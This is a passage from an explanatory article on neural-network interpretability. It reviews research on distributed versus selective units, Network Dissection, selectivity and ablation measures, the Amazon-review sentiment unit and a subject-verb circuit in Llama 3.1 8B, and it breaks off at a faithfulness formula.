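Representing each concept as a pattern over many units also helps a network to generalise. Suppose a network is taught that chimpanzees like onions, and the weights from the units active for chimpanzees change as a result. Gorillas share many of these units, so the network will now also predict that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not, the weights from the units common to all apes change back, and the link to onions remains in the weights from the units that distinguish chimpanzees. With one unit per animal, the network would need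 another mechanism to generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas. Sharing units is harmful, however, when similar things need unrelated responses.

Hinton and colleagues also showed that distributed networks can tolerate damage. They trained one to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words, with each meaning a random set of features. The 20 units between the letters and the meanings each helped represent many words. After training, the network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one of these units typically made it slightly less reliable on several words. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word. If each word had its own unit, removing one would have caused about 500 errors, all on the same word.

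In another test, they added noise to the weights until accuracy fell to 64.3%, then retrained the network on only some of the words. It also became much better at the words they had left out, because the same weights help to store all of them. Single units in such a network are harder to interpret, since a unit can contribute to many words without being essential to any.

### When patterns overlap

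The cost of overlapping patterns appears when a network has to represent several things at once. Take three concepts with the codes A = 110, B = 011 and C = 101, and suppose that a unit is on if any active concept needs it. A and B together then give 111, and so do A and C, so nobody can recover the pair from the result:

| Active together | Overlapping codes, units on or off | Overlapping codes, activations added | One unit per concept |
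|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 111 | 121 | 110 |
| A and C | 111 | 211 | 101 |
| B and C | 111 | 112 | 011 |

Adding the activations solves the problem in this case, but not in general. The codes 110 and 001 add up to 111, and so do 101 and 010. Researchers call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe. "Superposition" here means only that patterns are active together. (The term also names a later hypothesis about how a network stores more features than it has units.)

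Hinton and colleagues proposed using a separate group of units for each role. In "chimpanzees like onions", one group holds the pattern for whoever does the liking and another holds the pattern for what they like. This keeps the two apart, but it doesn't help if several things have the same role, as the words do in a list someone is trying to remember.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and three colleagues argued in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) that this need to hold several things at once pushes networks towards selective units. A network they trained on several words at a time developed units for particular letters and words. But distributed patterns are supposed to let a network handle new cases, so Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) asked in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* whether a network with selective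 units could also recall new words.

Their network had 200 hidden units (units between input and output) and used 30 letter codes, ten for each of the three positions in a word, which allowed 1,000 different words. They trained it on either 30 or 300 of these words, presented either singly or in lists of up to nine that the network had to repeat in order.

The selectivity score was a unit's lowest activation on any word with a given letter minus its highest activation on any word without it. A score of 1 means that every word with the letter activates the unit fully and no other word activates it at all. The score is a much stricter test than looking at a unit's top-activating examples, because a single exception can greatly lower it.

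| Training | Recall of new words | Units scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, vocabulary of 30 | 81% | 0 |
| Single words, vocabulary of 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists, vocabulary of 30 | Almost none | 0 |
| Lists, vocabulary of 300 | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

Selective units appeared only when the network had to hold lists from the large vocabulary. Across five repetitions of that condition, an average of 12.4 units scored above 0.5. Cutting the hidden units from 200 to as few as 10 made the single-word task harder but produced no such units, so difficulty alone does not explain them. Bowers and colleagues also rebuilt three earlier networks. The two that could recall new syllables had 18 and 12 highly selective units, and the one that failed with new letters had none.

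Their explanation builds on an idea from Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut, who designed the original list-learning network. An ambiguous blend is less of a problem if the network learns to guess the most likely familiar items. This works with 30 words, but the bias towards familiar items makes new words almost impossible to recall. With 300 words, too many familiar lists fit the same blend, so training produces letter units instead. The single-word results show that distributed patterns generalise well when nothing else is active.

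How selectively a unit responded to a letter was a poor guide to how much the network depended on that unit. On average, removing a unit that responded to a letter made the network fail on 25% of the words containing that letter and almost none of the others. One unit for "i" had a selectivity score of 0.99, the highest in the network, but removing it caused no failures. Removing the only unit for "x", which scored 0.86, also caused no failures. Removing a second "i" unit, which scored only 0.42, made the network fail on every word containing "i".

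These units stood for letters, so they don't show that each concept has its own unit. With 200 units, the network could not have had one for each of the 300 words. It represented a word as a combination of letters, just as Hinton's network represented a person as a combination of properties. Letter units that are either on or off also cannot distinguish the list "cat, bun" from "cut, ban", which has the same letters in the same positions. The network could tell these lists apart, so other units or finer differences in activation must have carried the remaining information.

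In an earlier version of the argument, Bowers claimed that recordings from highly selective brain cells favour local representation. Plaut and McClelland, who defend distributed coding, replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that he took too narrow a view of what distributed representations can be. A selective unit can belong to a distributed pattern, as unit 1 does in Hinton's network. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, call the debate "much ado about nothing", though they also accept that some cells may fire only for a particular object or category.

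The ambiguity is more serious when each pattern uses more units. Suppose there are 1,000 units and each concept activates a random ten. Two concepts together activate at most 20, and the chance that a third concept's ten units all lie among those is less than 1 in 10¹⁸. In Bowers's network, a single word strongly activated about 14% of the hidden units. Nine words that each activated a random 14% would together activate about three-quarters of the hidden units. Bowers and colleagues accept that distributed patterns can also work if a network avoids blending them, for instance by storing items in its weights or by switching rapidly between patterns. They don't rule out a network that could hold several new words at once using distributed patterns alone.

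In a comment reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, McClelland also replied to Asim Roy, another advocate of local representation. He noted that a place cell, a brain cell that fires when an animal is in a particular spot, can represent very different places in different environments. Someone who records from the cell in only one room could conclude that it detects one corner, and would then misinterpret its firing in another room.

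## Face and object units in image networks

Hinton's family trees and Bowers's word lists involved only a few dozen people or letters, and the researchers knew in advance which properties a unit might respond to. Units in a network trained on millions of photographs could respond to almost anything. Researchers have searched such networks for units that match familiar things like faces, lamps and buses. They have found many, but they disagree about how good the matches are.

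### A face unit learned without labels

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could develop a face detector without being told which pictures contained faces. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights on 1,000 machines for three days. They trained it to reconstruct each frame from its activations, with a penalty that pushed those activations towards zero.

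They then tested each unit as a face detector on 37,000 new pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds and kept the most accurate one. The best unit classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly. Always answering "no face" would be correct for 64.8% of them, so the best unit made about half as many errors.

Picking the best of many units and thresholds would flatter even a useless network, so it helps to compare this result with similar searches elsewhere:

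| Best result among | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Units of the same network before training | 67.0% |
| First-layer units after training | 71.0% |
| Units of a network that saw no faces in training | 72.5% |
| 100,000 simple filters made from training pictures | 74.0% |
| All units of the trained network | 81.7% |

In the untrained network, the search gained only about two percentage points over the baseline, so selection explains little of the result. Le and colleagues also retrained the network after removing every frame in which a standard program found a face. Accuracy dropped to 72.5%, which suggests that much of the unit's accuracy depends on faces in particular. The faces and the other pictures came from different photo collections, so a unit could do fairly well by responding to differences in style. Those differences were also available to the retrained network, so they probably don't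 explain the drop.

The unit still responded to faces after the researchers shifted, resized or turned them, though they tried this with only a few faces. Other units distinguished cat faces from other pictures with about 75% accuracy, and human bodies with about 77%. Accuracy figures like these combine misses and false alarms, so they don't show how likely a picture is to contain a face when the face unit fires.

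### Object units in a scene network

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The photographs had no object labels. The network was convolutional, meaning that each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image. The unit's output is therefore a grid of activations, called an activation map, that shows where in the image it responds.

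The researchers first tested whether the network used objects to recognize scenes. They removed pieces of each picture one by one, always choosing the piece whose removal least lowered the network's score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed was still there at the end in 87% of bedroom pictures, and the paintings were in 81% of art gallery pictures.

They then gave online workers the 60 pictures that activated each unit most, cropped to the regions where it was active. The workers named the common theme and marked the pictures that didn't fit it. A unit's precision was the share of its pictures that fitted the theme, and about 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Among the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit preferring a particular type of lamp. Another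 115 did not respond to any object.

The number of units for an object correlated with how common the object was (0.54), but more strongly with how often it was the best clue to the scene (0.84). Like Hinton's network, this one mostly encoded what its task required.

However, the workers saw only the 60 pictures that activated each unit most strongly. A lamp unit with 90% precision on those pictures might still miss most lamps, and it might respond almost as strongly to many other things.

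### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They assembled pictures in which people had marked where each of 1,197 concepts appears, usually pixel by pixel. The concepts range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Labelling a unit takes four steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation map. Set the threshold so that 0.5% of the unit's activations, counting every position in every picture, lie above it.
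2. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture and mark the regions where the activation passes the threshold.
3. Compare these regions with the regions that people marked for each concept, and compute the score below.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score is intersection over union (IoU), the one Freiesleben discussed. It is the area that both the unit and people marked, divided by the area that either marked, with both areas added up over all the pictures. If a unit marks 500 pixels, people marked 700 as "lamp", and 200 pixels are in both sets, the score is 200 ÷ (500 + 700 − 200) = 0.2.

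A cut-off of 0.04 is very lenient. How lenient depends on how much of the pictures the concept covers, because the unit always marks 0.5% of the area. For a unit that only just passes, the arithmetic works out as follows:

| Share of the area that the concept covers | Share of the unit's regions that show the concept | Share of the concept that the unit marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 23% |
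| 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 42% | 4.2% |

In each case, most of what the unit marks is something else. But the label isn't arbitrary, because a unit that marked regions at random would hit a concept covering 5% of the area only 5% of the time, and this unit hits it 42% of the time. The cut-off can also be too strict. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the area, a unit that marks only 0.5% of the area can't reach the 0.04 cut-off, even if it marks nothing but that concept.

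Bau and colleagues, who mainly wanted to compare networks, report that other cut-offs change the number of labelled units but not how the networks rank. They also asked people whether the labels fitted the pictures that most activated each unit. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

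Some disagreements resemble the one about the frog, between "bug" and "small dark moving thing". The method labelled one unit "crosswalk", while people called it "horizontal lines". Both descriptions fit the unit's strongest responses, but they predict different responses to other pictures.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found a hint that many labels of this kind describe appearance more than objects. They took a network trained to recognise objects and trained it further to recognise scenes. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 117 changed labels, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. Of these, 96 moved to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour, and only 13 to a similar type of object. A unit would be easier to turn into a waterfall detector if it had been responding to white,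 uneven surfaces than if it had been responding to dogs as such. The changes don't prove that the old labels were wrong, however, because the further training had changed the network's weights.

### Are single units special?

Four years before Network Dissection, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. They looked at the pictures that activated a unit most and saw that these had something in common, such as a diagonal stroke in handwritten digits. Then they did the same for random directions, which combine many units with random weights, and those pictures seemed to have just as much in common.

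Bau and colleagues tested whether random directions in a layer match concepts as well as its units do. They rotated the layer, replacing the activations of its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them, from which the original activations could be recovered exactly. The number of concepts with a match fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues later found a drop in two more networks.

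A small example shows how both observations can be correct. Suppose one unit outputs 4 when there is a lamp and another outputs 4 when there is a bed, and that both output 0 otherwise. Rotating these activations (a₁, a₂) by 45 degrees gives (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₂ − a₁)/√2:

| Picture | Lamp unit, bed unit | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | 4, 0 | 2.8, −2.8 |
| Bed only | 0, 4 | 2.8, 2.8 |
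| Lamp and bed | 4, 4 | 5.7, 0 |

The top-activating examples for a₁ + a₂ all contain a lamp and a bed. They would look like bedrooms, and Szegedy and colleagues' method would count the direction as meaningful. But desk lamps and hospital beds also activate the direction, more weakly. Network Dissection can detect this because it compares regions across the whole dataset. Zhou, Bau and colleagues describe a real case in which a mixture of units had top pictures that consistently showed heads, but the mixture matched heads less well over all the pictures.

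The rotation did not harm the network's abilities. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums, and suitably adjusted weights keep those sums the same. When the researchers retrained the later layers of one network, it reached 51.7% accuracy with a rotated layer and 51.9% with the original.

This works because the rotation is applied to the layer's outputs. Rotating the sums before they go through the activation function would be different, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. For example, ReLU turns the sums (3, −3) into (3, 0). If we first rotate them clockwise by 45 degrees, we get (0, −4.2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and later layers cannot recover the 3. The units' axes are therefore "privileged", meaning that the network's arithmetic treats them differently from other directions.

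Training has a reason to align concepts with units when each unit outputs zero for any sum below zero. A lamp unit with a bias of −1 can ignore weak evidence for a lamp, say 0.4, because the sum stays below zero. If the unit also responds to beds, a bed in the picture can lift the sum above zero, and the weak evidence for a lamp then affects the output. But this is only one of several pressures on training, and concepts can still end up spread over many units. Bau and colleagues found far fewer detectors in a network with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each unit's values during training, even though the network was slightly more accurate. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a layer's axes to rotate as it learns.

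The rotation test also compares units only with random directions. A carefully chosen direction may match a concept better than any unit does, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites several studies that found directions for single features. But it also points out that doubling a layer's activations can switch units in later layers on or off, so doubling the activation along a direction can change the kind of effect it has.

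### How selective are the best units?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, asked how well the apparent detectors perform over a whole dataset. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, and kept the roughly 720,000 that it classified correctly. They applied several measures of selectivity to more than 5,000 of AlexNet's units.

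Unit 1199 in one of the later layers looks like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies. Of the 60 pictures that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 98%. It also does well on a measure that compares average activations:

(average for monarchs − average for other pictures) ÷ (sum of the two averages)

This would be 1 if other pictures never activated the unit, and for unit 1199 it is 0.92.

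But the dataset has 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that lets through only the top 60 pictures misses 95% of the monarchs. Seventy-two monarchs don't activate the unit at all. The average is also misleading, because more than four-fifths of all the pictures give the unit an activation of exactly zero. This keeps the average for other pictures low even though about 120,000 of them activate the unit.

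Gale and colleagues also chose a threshold to balance these errors as well as possible. It maximises informedness, which is the share of monarchs above the threshold plus the share of other pictures below it, minus 1. Unit 1199 has a high score, 0.82, but they report that over 99% of the pictures above this threshold do not show monarchs. (Their score and picture counts imply slightly less, at most about 98.7%.) As with the buffet unit, the concept is rare. Only about one picture in 580 shows a monarch, and informedness does not account for that.

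No hidden unit did much better. With a threshold high enough to exclude every picture from other categories, the best unit caught only 8% of its own. Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit might reasonably be called a "detector" if, at some threshold, it catches more examples than it misses and is right more often than wrong. They conclude that none of the hidden units they studied were detectors. They accept that these units have some connection with their categories, and that ablating the most selective ones tends to do the most harm to recognition of those categories. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) also uses this kind of test.

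Gale and colleagues also examined the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three other networks. None reached 75% precision on its top 60 pictures, and one had a precision of zero. This part of the criticism is less secure because the two methods measure different things. Network Dissection tests whether the active region lies on a bus, while Gale and colleagues tested whether the whole picture belonged to a bus category. A unit that responds to a bus in the background of a street scene could therefore count as a success on the first test and a false alarm on the second.

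Another popular way to label a unit is to generate pictures that activate it as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues showed such pictures to volunteers and asked whether they had an object in common. Fewer than 5% of the hidden units tested had pictures in which at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object. For those units, the object usually differed from the category of the real photograph that activated the unit most. For example, the volunteers saw dogs in one unit's pictures, but photographs of computer monitors activated that unit most on average.

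Some of the confusion arises because a single score can mix up how much a unit tells us about a concept with how specialised it is. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, measure these separately. Saliency is the mutual information between a unit's activation and a concept, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Selectivity is the concept's share of the unit's total:

selectivity = saliency for this concept ÷ sum of the unit's saliencies for all concepts

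If a unit has a saliency of 0.2 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of two other conditions, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.5. The researchers shuffled the concept labels repeatedly to estimate the scores expected by chance. In a network that makes predictions from hospital records, under 1% of the units scored above chance on both saliency and selectivity. Adding a concept to the list can only lower a unit's selectivity, so selectivity scores from different lists are not comparable.

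### What a "snowy mountain" firing is worth

The problem with rare concepts persists in recent work. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, used Concept Induction to label the 64 units in a late layer of a network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of scene. The method starts with one set of pictures that activate a unit strongly and another that activate it weakly. A program then searches a large hierarchy of Wikipedia categories for a description that fits the objects in the first set but not those in the second.

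The result depends on how the pictures are divided. In an early version of the method, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, tried three ways of dividing them. They counted a picture as activating the unit if the unit's activation reached half its maximum or, in one version, if it exceeded zero. They compared these pictures with either all the rest or only those with an activation of exactly zero. They also tested labels on pictures from Google searches, but some of these didn't show the intended concept. For example, a search for "edifice" returned photographs of a watch with that name.

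Sen Sarma and colleagues likewise tested each label on pictures from Google, and confirmed it if at least 80% of the pictures for that label activated the unit. They confirmed 32 labels this way. Like Freiesleben's coactivation condition, this rule doesn't penalize a unit for firing at other things. (They also tested whether activations were higher for the right pictures, and 29 of the 32 units passed.)

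Unit 0 received the label "snowy mountain". It fired on 95% of the pictures of snowy mountains and on 52.57% of the others. If p is the share of all pictures that show a snowy mountain, the chance that a firing is correct is

0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.5257(1 − p))

With p = 0.01, this is 0.0095 ÷ 0.5299, or about 1.8%. The answer depends heavily on p:

| Pictures with a snowy mountain | Chance of one if the unit fires | Chance of one if it doesn't |
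|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 17% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 64% | 9.5% |

The unit is much better at ruling snowy mountains out than at detecting them. When it fires, the odds of a snowy mountain rise by a factor of only 1.8, but when it doesn't, they fall by a factor of about 9.5. Some of the "other" pictures may have shown snowy mountains, because another unit had the label "snow, mountain", but one label among about 30 can't account for a false-alarm rate of 53%. The "dishwasher" unit has one of the best records in the study, firing on 96.2% of the right pictures and 24.58% of the others. If 1% of pictures showed a dishwasher, even this unit would be right only 3.8% of the times it fired.

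These figures reflect the threshold more than the unit. The published medians imply that a unit counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero. In a smaller set of test pictures, unit 0 had a median activation of 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for everything else. A threshold of 3 would probably remove many false alarms while missing few snowy mountains. Unit 28, the "cars" unit, fired on 97.5% of the pictures of cars, but its median activations were 1.58 for cars and 1.03 for other things, so no threshold is likely to make it a good detector.

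### Guarantees and verification

Two recent methods try to establish when a label can be trusted. Yan and colleagues, who define labelling as choosing the most similar concept from a list, asked how far the similarity in a set of test pictures can differ from the true similarity. If the measure of similarity is accuracy, then with probability 1 − δ the error for every concept on the list is at most

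r = √( ln(2C/δ) ÷ 2n )

where C is the number of concepts and n is the number of pictures. The chosen concept is then at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023 and the gap is at most 0.046.

The guarantee is much weaker for more informative measures. For IoU, n is only the number of pictures in which the unit fires or the concept appears. If 600 of the 10,000 pictures qualify, the gap can be as large as 0.19, which is too large to distinguish many good labels from poor ones. Reducing it to 0.04 would require about 13,000 qualifying pictures, or about 220,000 pictures in total.

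Accuracy has the tightest guarantee, but it is a poor measure for rare concepts because a unit can be highly accurate even when most of its firings are wrong. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, the concept appears in 0.1% of pictures and the unit fires on 5% of all pictures. The unit fires on 90% of the pictures that contain the concept, and its accuracy is 95%, but only 1.8% of its firings are correct.

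Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They draw 100 sets of pictures at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and label the unit again for each set. They then give the unit a short list instead of a single label, adding the most frequent labels until the list accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Under certain assumptions, they can put a lower limit on the probability that this list contains the right concept.

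The proof relies on demanding assumptions. The right concept must be among the candidates, and its true similarity must exceed every other candidate's by a fixed margin. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all use the same pictures. In the paper's chest X-ray example, all 100 runs could agree on "lung opacity" even if the unit responds to one hospital's markings.

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use newly generated pictures to test proposed concepts for a unit. To exclude units without a clear preference, they keep only those whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median. For each remaining unit, they take the 20 pictures that activate it most, crop them to the active region, and group the crops that look alike. A model that matches pictures with text proposes concepts for each group, and an image generator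 makes new pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these new pictures that activate the unit more than 99% of the original pictures do.

For one unit, the method proposed the labels "curly dense coat" and "small round beards", which had activation rates of 98% and 26%. The second label was probably wrong, even though it came from pictures that strongly activated the unit. Across many units in one network, the average rate was 86%, compared with 45% to 58% for earlier methods. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, because Ji and colleagues drop concepts with below-average rates and then average the rest. A fairer comparison is their method without the verification step, which scored 73%, still clearly better than the earlier methods. The average fell to 75% for a network trained on satellite photographs, which the image generator imitates poorly.

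The activation rate measures only how often the unit fires when the concept is present. But the threshold also limits the number of false alarms, because it lets the unit fire on just 1% of the original pictures. If about 1% of those pictures show a curly coat and the unit fires on nearly all of them, then nearly all its firings are correct. If only 0.1% of the pictures show one, at most a tenth of the unit's firings can be correct.

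## The sentiment unit: carrying information and being used

The pictures that Ji and colleagues generated test when a unit fires, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. A unit that separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones shows why this needs a separate test, since even a very accurate unit may not matter to the network.

### One unit out of 4,096

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next character. The training used no labels for which reviews were favourable. The network is recurrent, so it reads text one character at a time and keeps a running summary. At each step, its 4,096 units compute new activations from the latest character and the previous step's activations.

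Radford and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the activations at the end of each review. The classifier gives each unit a weight, adds up the weighted activations and labels the review "positive" or "negative". One unit stood out. Its activations on IMDB film reviews fell into two distinct groups, and a single threshold between them classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Positive and negative reviews are equally common in this dataset, so the problem with rare concepts doesn't arise.

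The unit also affects what the network writes. To generate text, the network predicts a character, adds it to the text and repeats. With the unit fixed at +1 throughout, the network wrote praise such as "Best hammock ever!" With the unit fixed at −1, it wrote complaints, including "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative samples still contain praise, and one opens with "Great little item." Radford and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed only a few samples for each setting and did not measure how often the text matched the intended sentiment.

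### Reading sentiment without the unit

Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the network retains, because adding the other 4,095 units raises accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points. But that small gain doesn't show that the other units lack the information, since they would add nothing even if each were an exact copy of the sentiment unit. Finding out what they carry requires measuring their accuracy without the sentiment unit.

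Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this with the same network. They trained new classifiers for four sets of reviews:

| Reviews | All units | Sentiment unit only | All except the sentiment unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford film reviews | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
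| IMDB film reviews | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

Leaving out the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and slightly raised it on the Stanford reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest also tested 1,000 random groups of 100 units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford reviews.

Weak clues can add up in this way. If 101 units were each right only 57% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 92% of the time. Real units make related errors, so combining them improves accuracy less, but a network can still carry a concept across many units that nobody would call detectors.

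A unit is sufficient for reading a concept if a classifier can recover the concept from that unit alone, and necessary if no classifier can recover it without that unit. The sentiment unit is nearly sufficient and not at all necessary. Both are facts about an outside classifier, so Harding's distinction between carrying information and using it applies. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs, but it stayed active in the network as the network processed each review. Because every unit's activation feeds into the others at the next step, some of the sentiment information in the other units may have come from the sentiment unit.

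One could test whether the network depends on the unit by fixing the unit's activation while the network processes text and checking whether its predictions of the text get worse. Neither paper reports this test. The generated reviews show that the unit can influence the network's output, but other units might do the same job if it were missing.

The label "sentiment" also needs qualification. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test review, the classifier that used all the final activations fell to 52% accuracy, little better than guessing. One added word hardly mattered for the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten brought accuracy down to 50%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole review was barely affected. Donnelly and Roegiest did not run this test on the sentiment unit alone, but Radford and colleagues describe its activation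 as following the local sentiment of the text. Whether the latest passage is favourable therefore probably predicts the unit's activation better than whether the whole review is favourable.

Later language models also represent sentiment compactly. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of it across a range of models, and that intervening on this direction changes their behaviour. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), researchers ranked the units in each layer by their contribution to an emotion and set the top ones to zero. Removing two to four units per layer sharply lowered the emotion's score, and removing up to 128 lowered it only slightly more. The score measures the emotion's direction inside the network rather than the text the model writes, so it shows which units build the representation but not how much the output depends on it.

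### Does removing a selective unit do more damage?

Ablating many units in turn can show whether the units that respond most selectively also matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in networks that classify images. They scored each unit's selectivity by comparing average activations, the measure on which the monarch butterfly unit scored so highly. Then they set the unit to zero and recorded how much the network's overall error grew.

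Selectivity hardly predicted the damage. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 would mean that damage always rose with selectivity. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

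Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalise well depend less on individual units. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. These networks lost accuracy faster than normally trained ones as the researchers removed units. Among 200 networks trained on the correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst.

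*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* measured accuracy on individual classes as well as overall. In a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene, one unit responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Every class had the same number of test pictures, so these two drops together lower the overall figure by only 38 ÷ 365, or about 0.1 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. More than half the units in the same layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

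Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the effect of any change, but it does so for random directions too, and the damage from removing those was less concentrated in a single class. The researchers also removed several units at once, choosing the ones whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Removing five such units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

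The two studies agree when compared on the same measure. In the scene network too, switching off more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found. It also tended to reduce accuracy more on the worst-affected class. A concept detector should matter mainly for classes that involve its concept, so accuracy on specific classes is the better test. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, found a similar pattern in three models that process speech. Switching off units selected for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion, and amplifying them biased the models' answers towards it.

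### Training with more or less selectivity

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it has learned to work with. It can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing what training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

If α is negative, training favours units that respond similarly to all classes. If α is positive, it favours selective units.

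One network, trained on 200 kinds of object, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, the network was still as accurate as the original. Another network, trained on ten classes, lost only about 2% of its accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

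The penalty could shift selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective weighted combination of units. In most layers, this combination also became less selective, so the selectivity had not simply shifted. In the last two convolutional layers, its selectivity stayed about the same, which suggests that directions near the output still separated the classes well.

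These results concern selectivity for classes, but a unit can perfectly detect a concept that several classes share. Six of the ten classes are kinds of animal. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for every animal and 0 for everything else. Its average is 10 for its best class and 50 ÷ 9, or 5.6, for the other nine, so its selectivity (the difference divided by the sum) is 4.4 ÷ 15.6, or 0.29. That is not far above the ordinary network's average of 0.22, even though the unit detects animals perfectly. The twentyfold reduction is harder to explain this way, because with an average near 0.01, very few units can be detectors of this kind.

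Leavitt and Morcos's networks show that good classification doesn't require selective units, but not that an ordinary network can do without the selective units it has learned to use, such as the bed unit.

### A few hundred units for subject and verb

Several units can jointly produce a behaviour, so it makes sense to look for the whole group. Researchers call such a group and its connections a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite.

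The model has about 459,000 feed-forward units, too many to test every group, so Arora and colleagues estimated each unit's contribution with relevance patching (RelP). RelP multiplies the change in the unit's activation between the two sentences by the rate at which the model's preference for the right verb changes with that activation. If a unit's activation is 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and an increase of 1 strengthens the preference by 0.2, the unit's estimated contribution is 0.4.

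The rate is hard to calculate because activation functions are nonlinear, so a rate that holds for a tiny change may not hold all the way from 1 to 3. RelP treats each activation function as multiplication by a fixed number, chosen to give the correct output for the sentence in question. It also holds fixed how strongly each word draws on the others, and when two quantities are multiplied, it gives each half the credit. It can then score every unit with one backward pass through the network.

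These scores only rank the units. To test the top-ranked group, Arora and colleagues went back to the original model and set all the other feed-forward units to their averages. They measured how much of the model's preference survived:

faithfulness = (preference with only the group intact − preference with every unit ablated) ÷ (preference of the full model − preference with every unit ablated)

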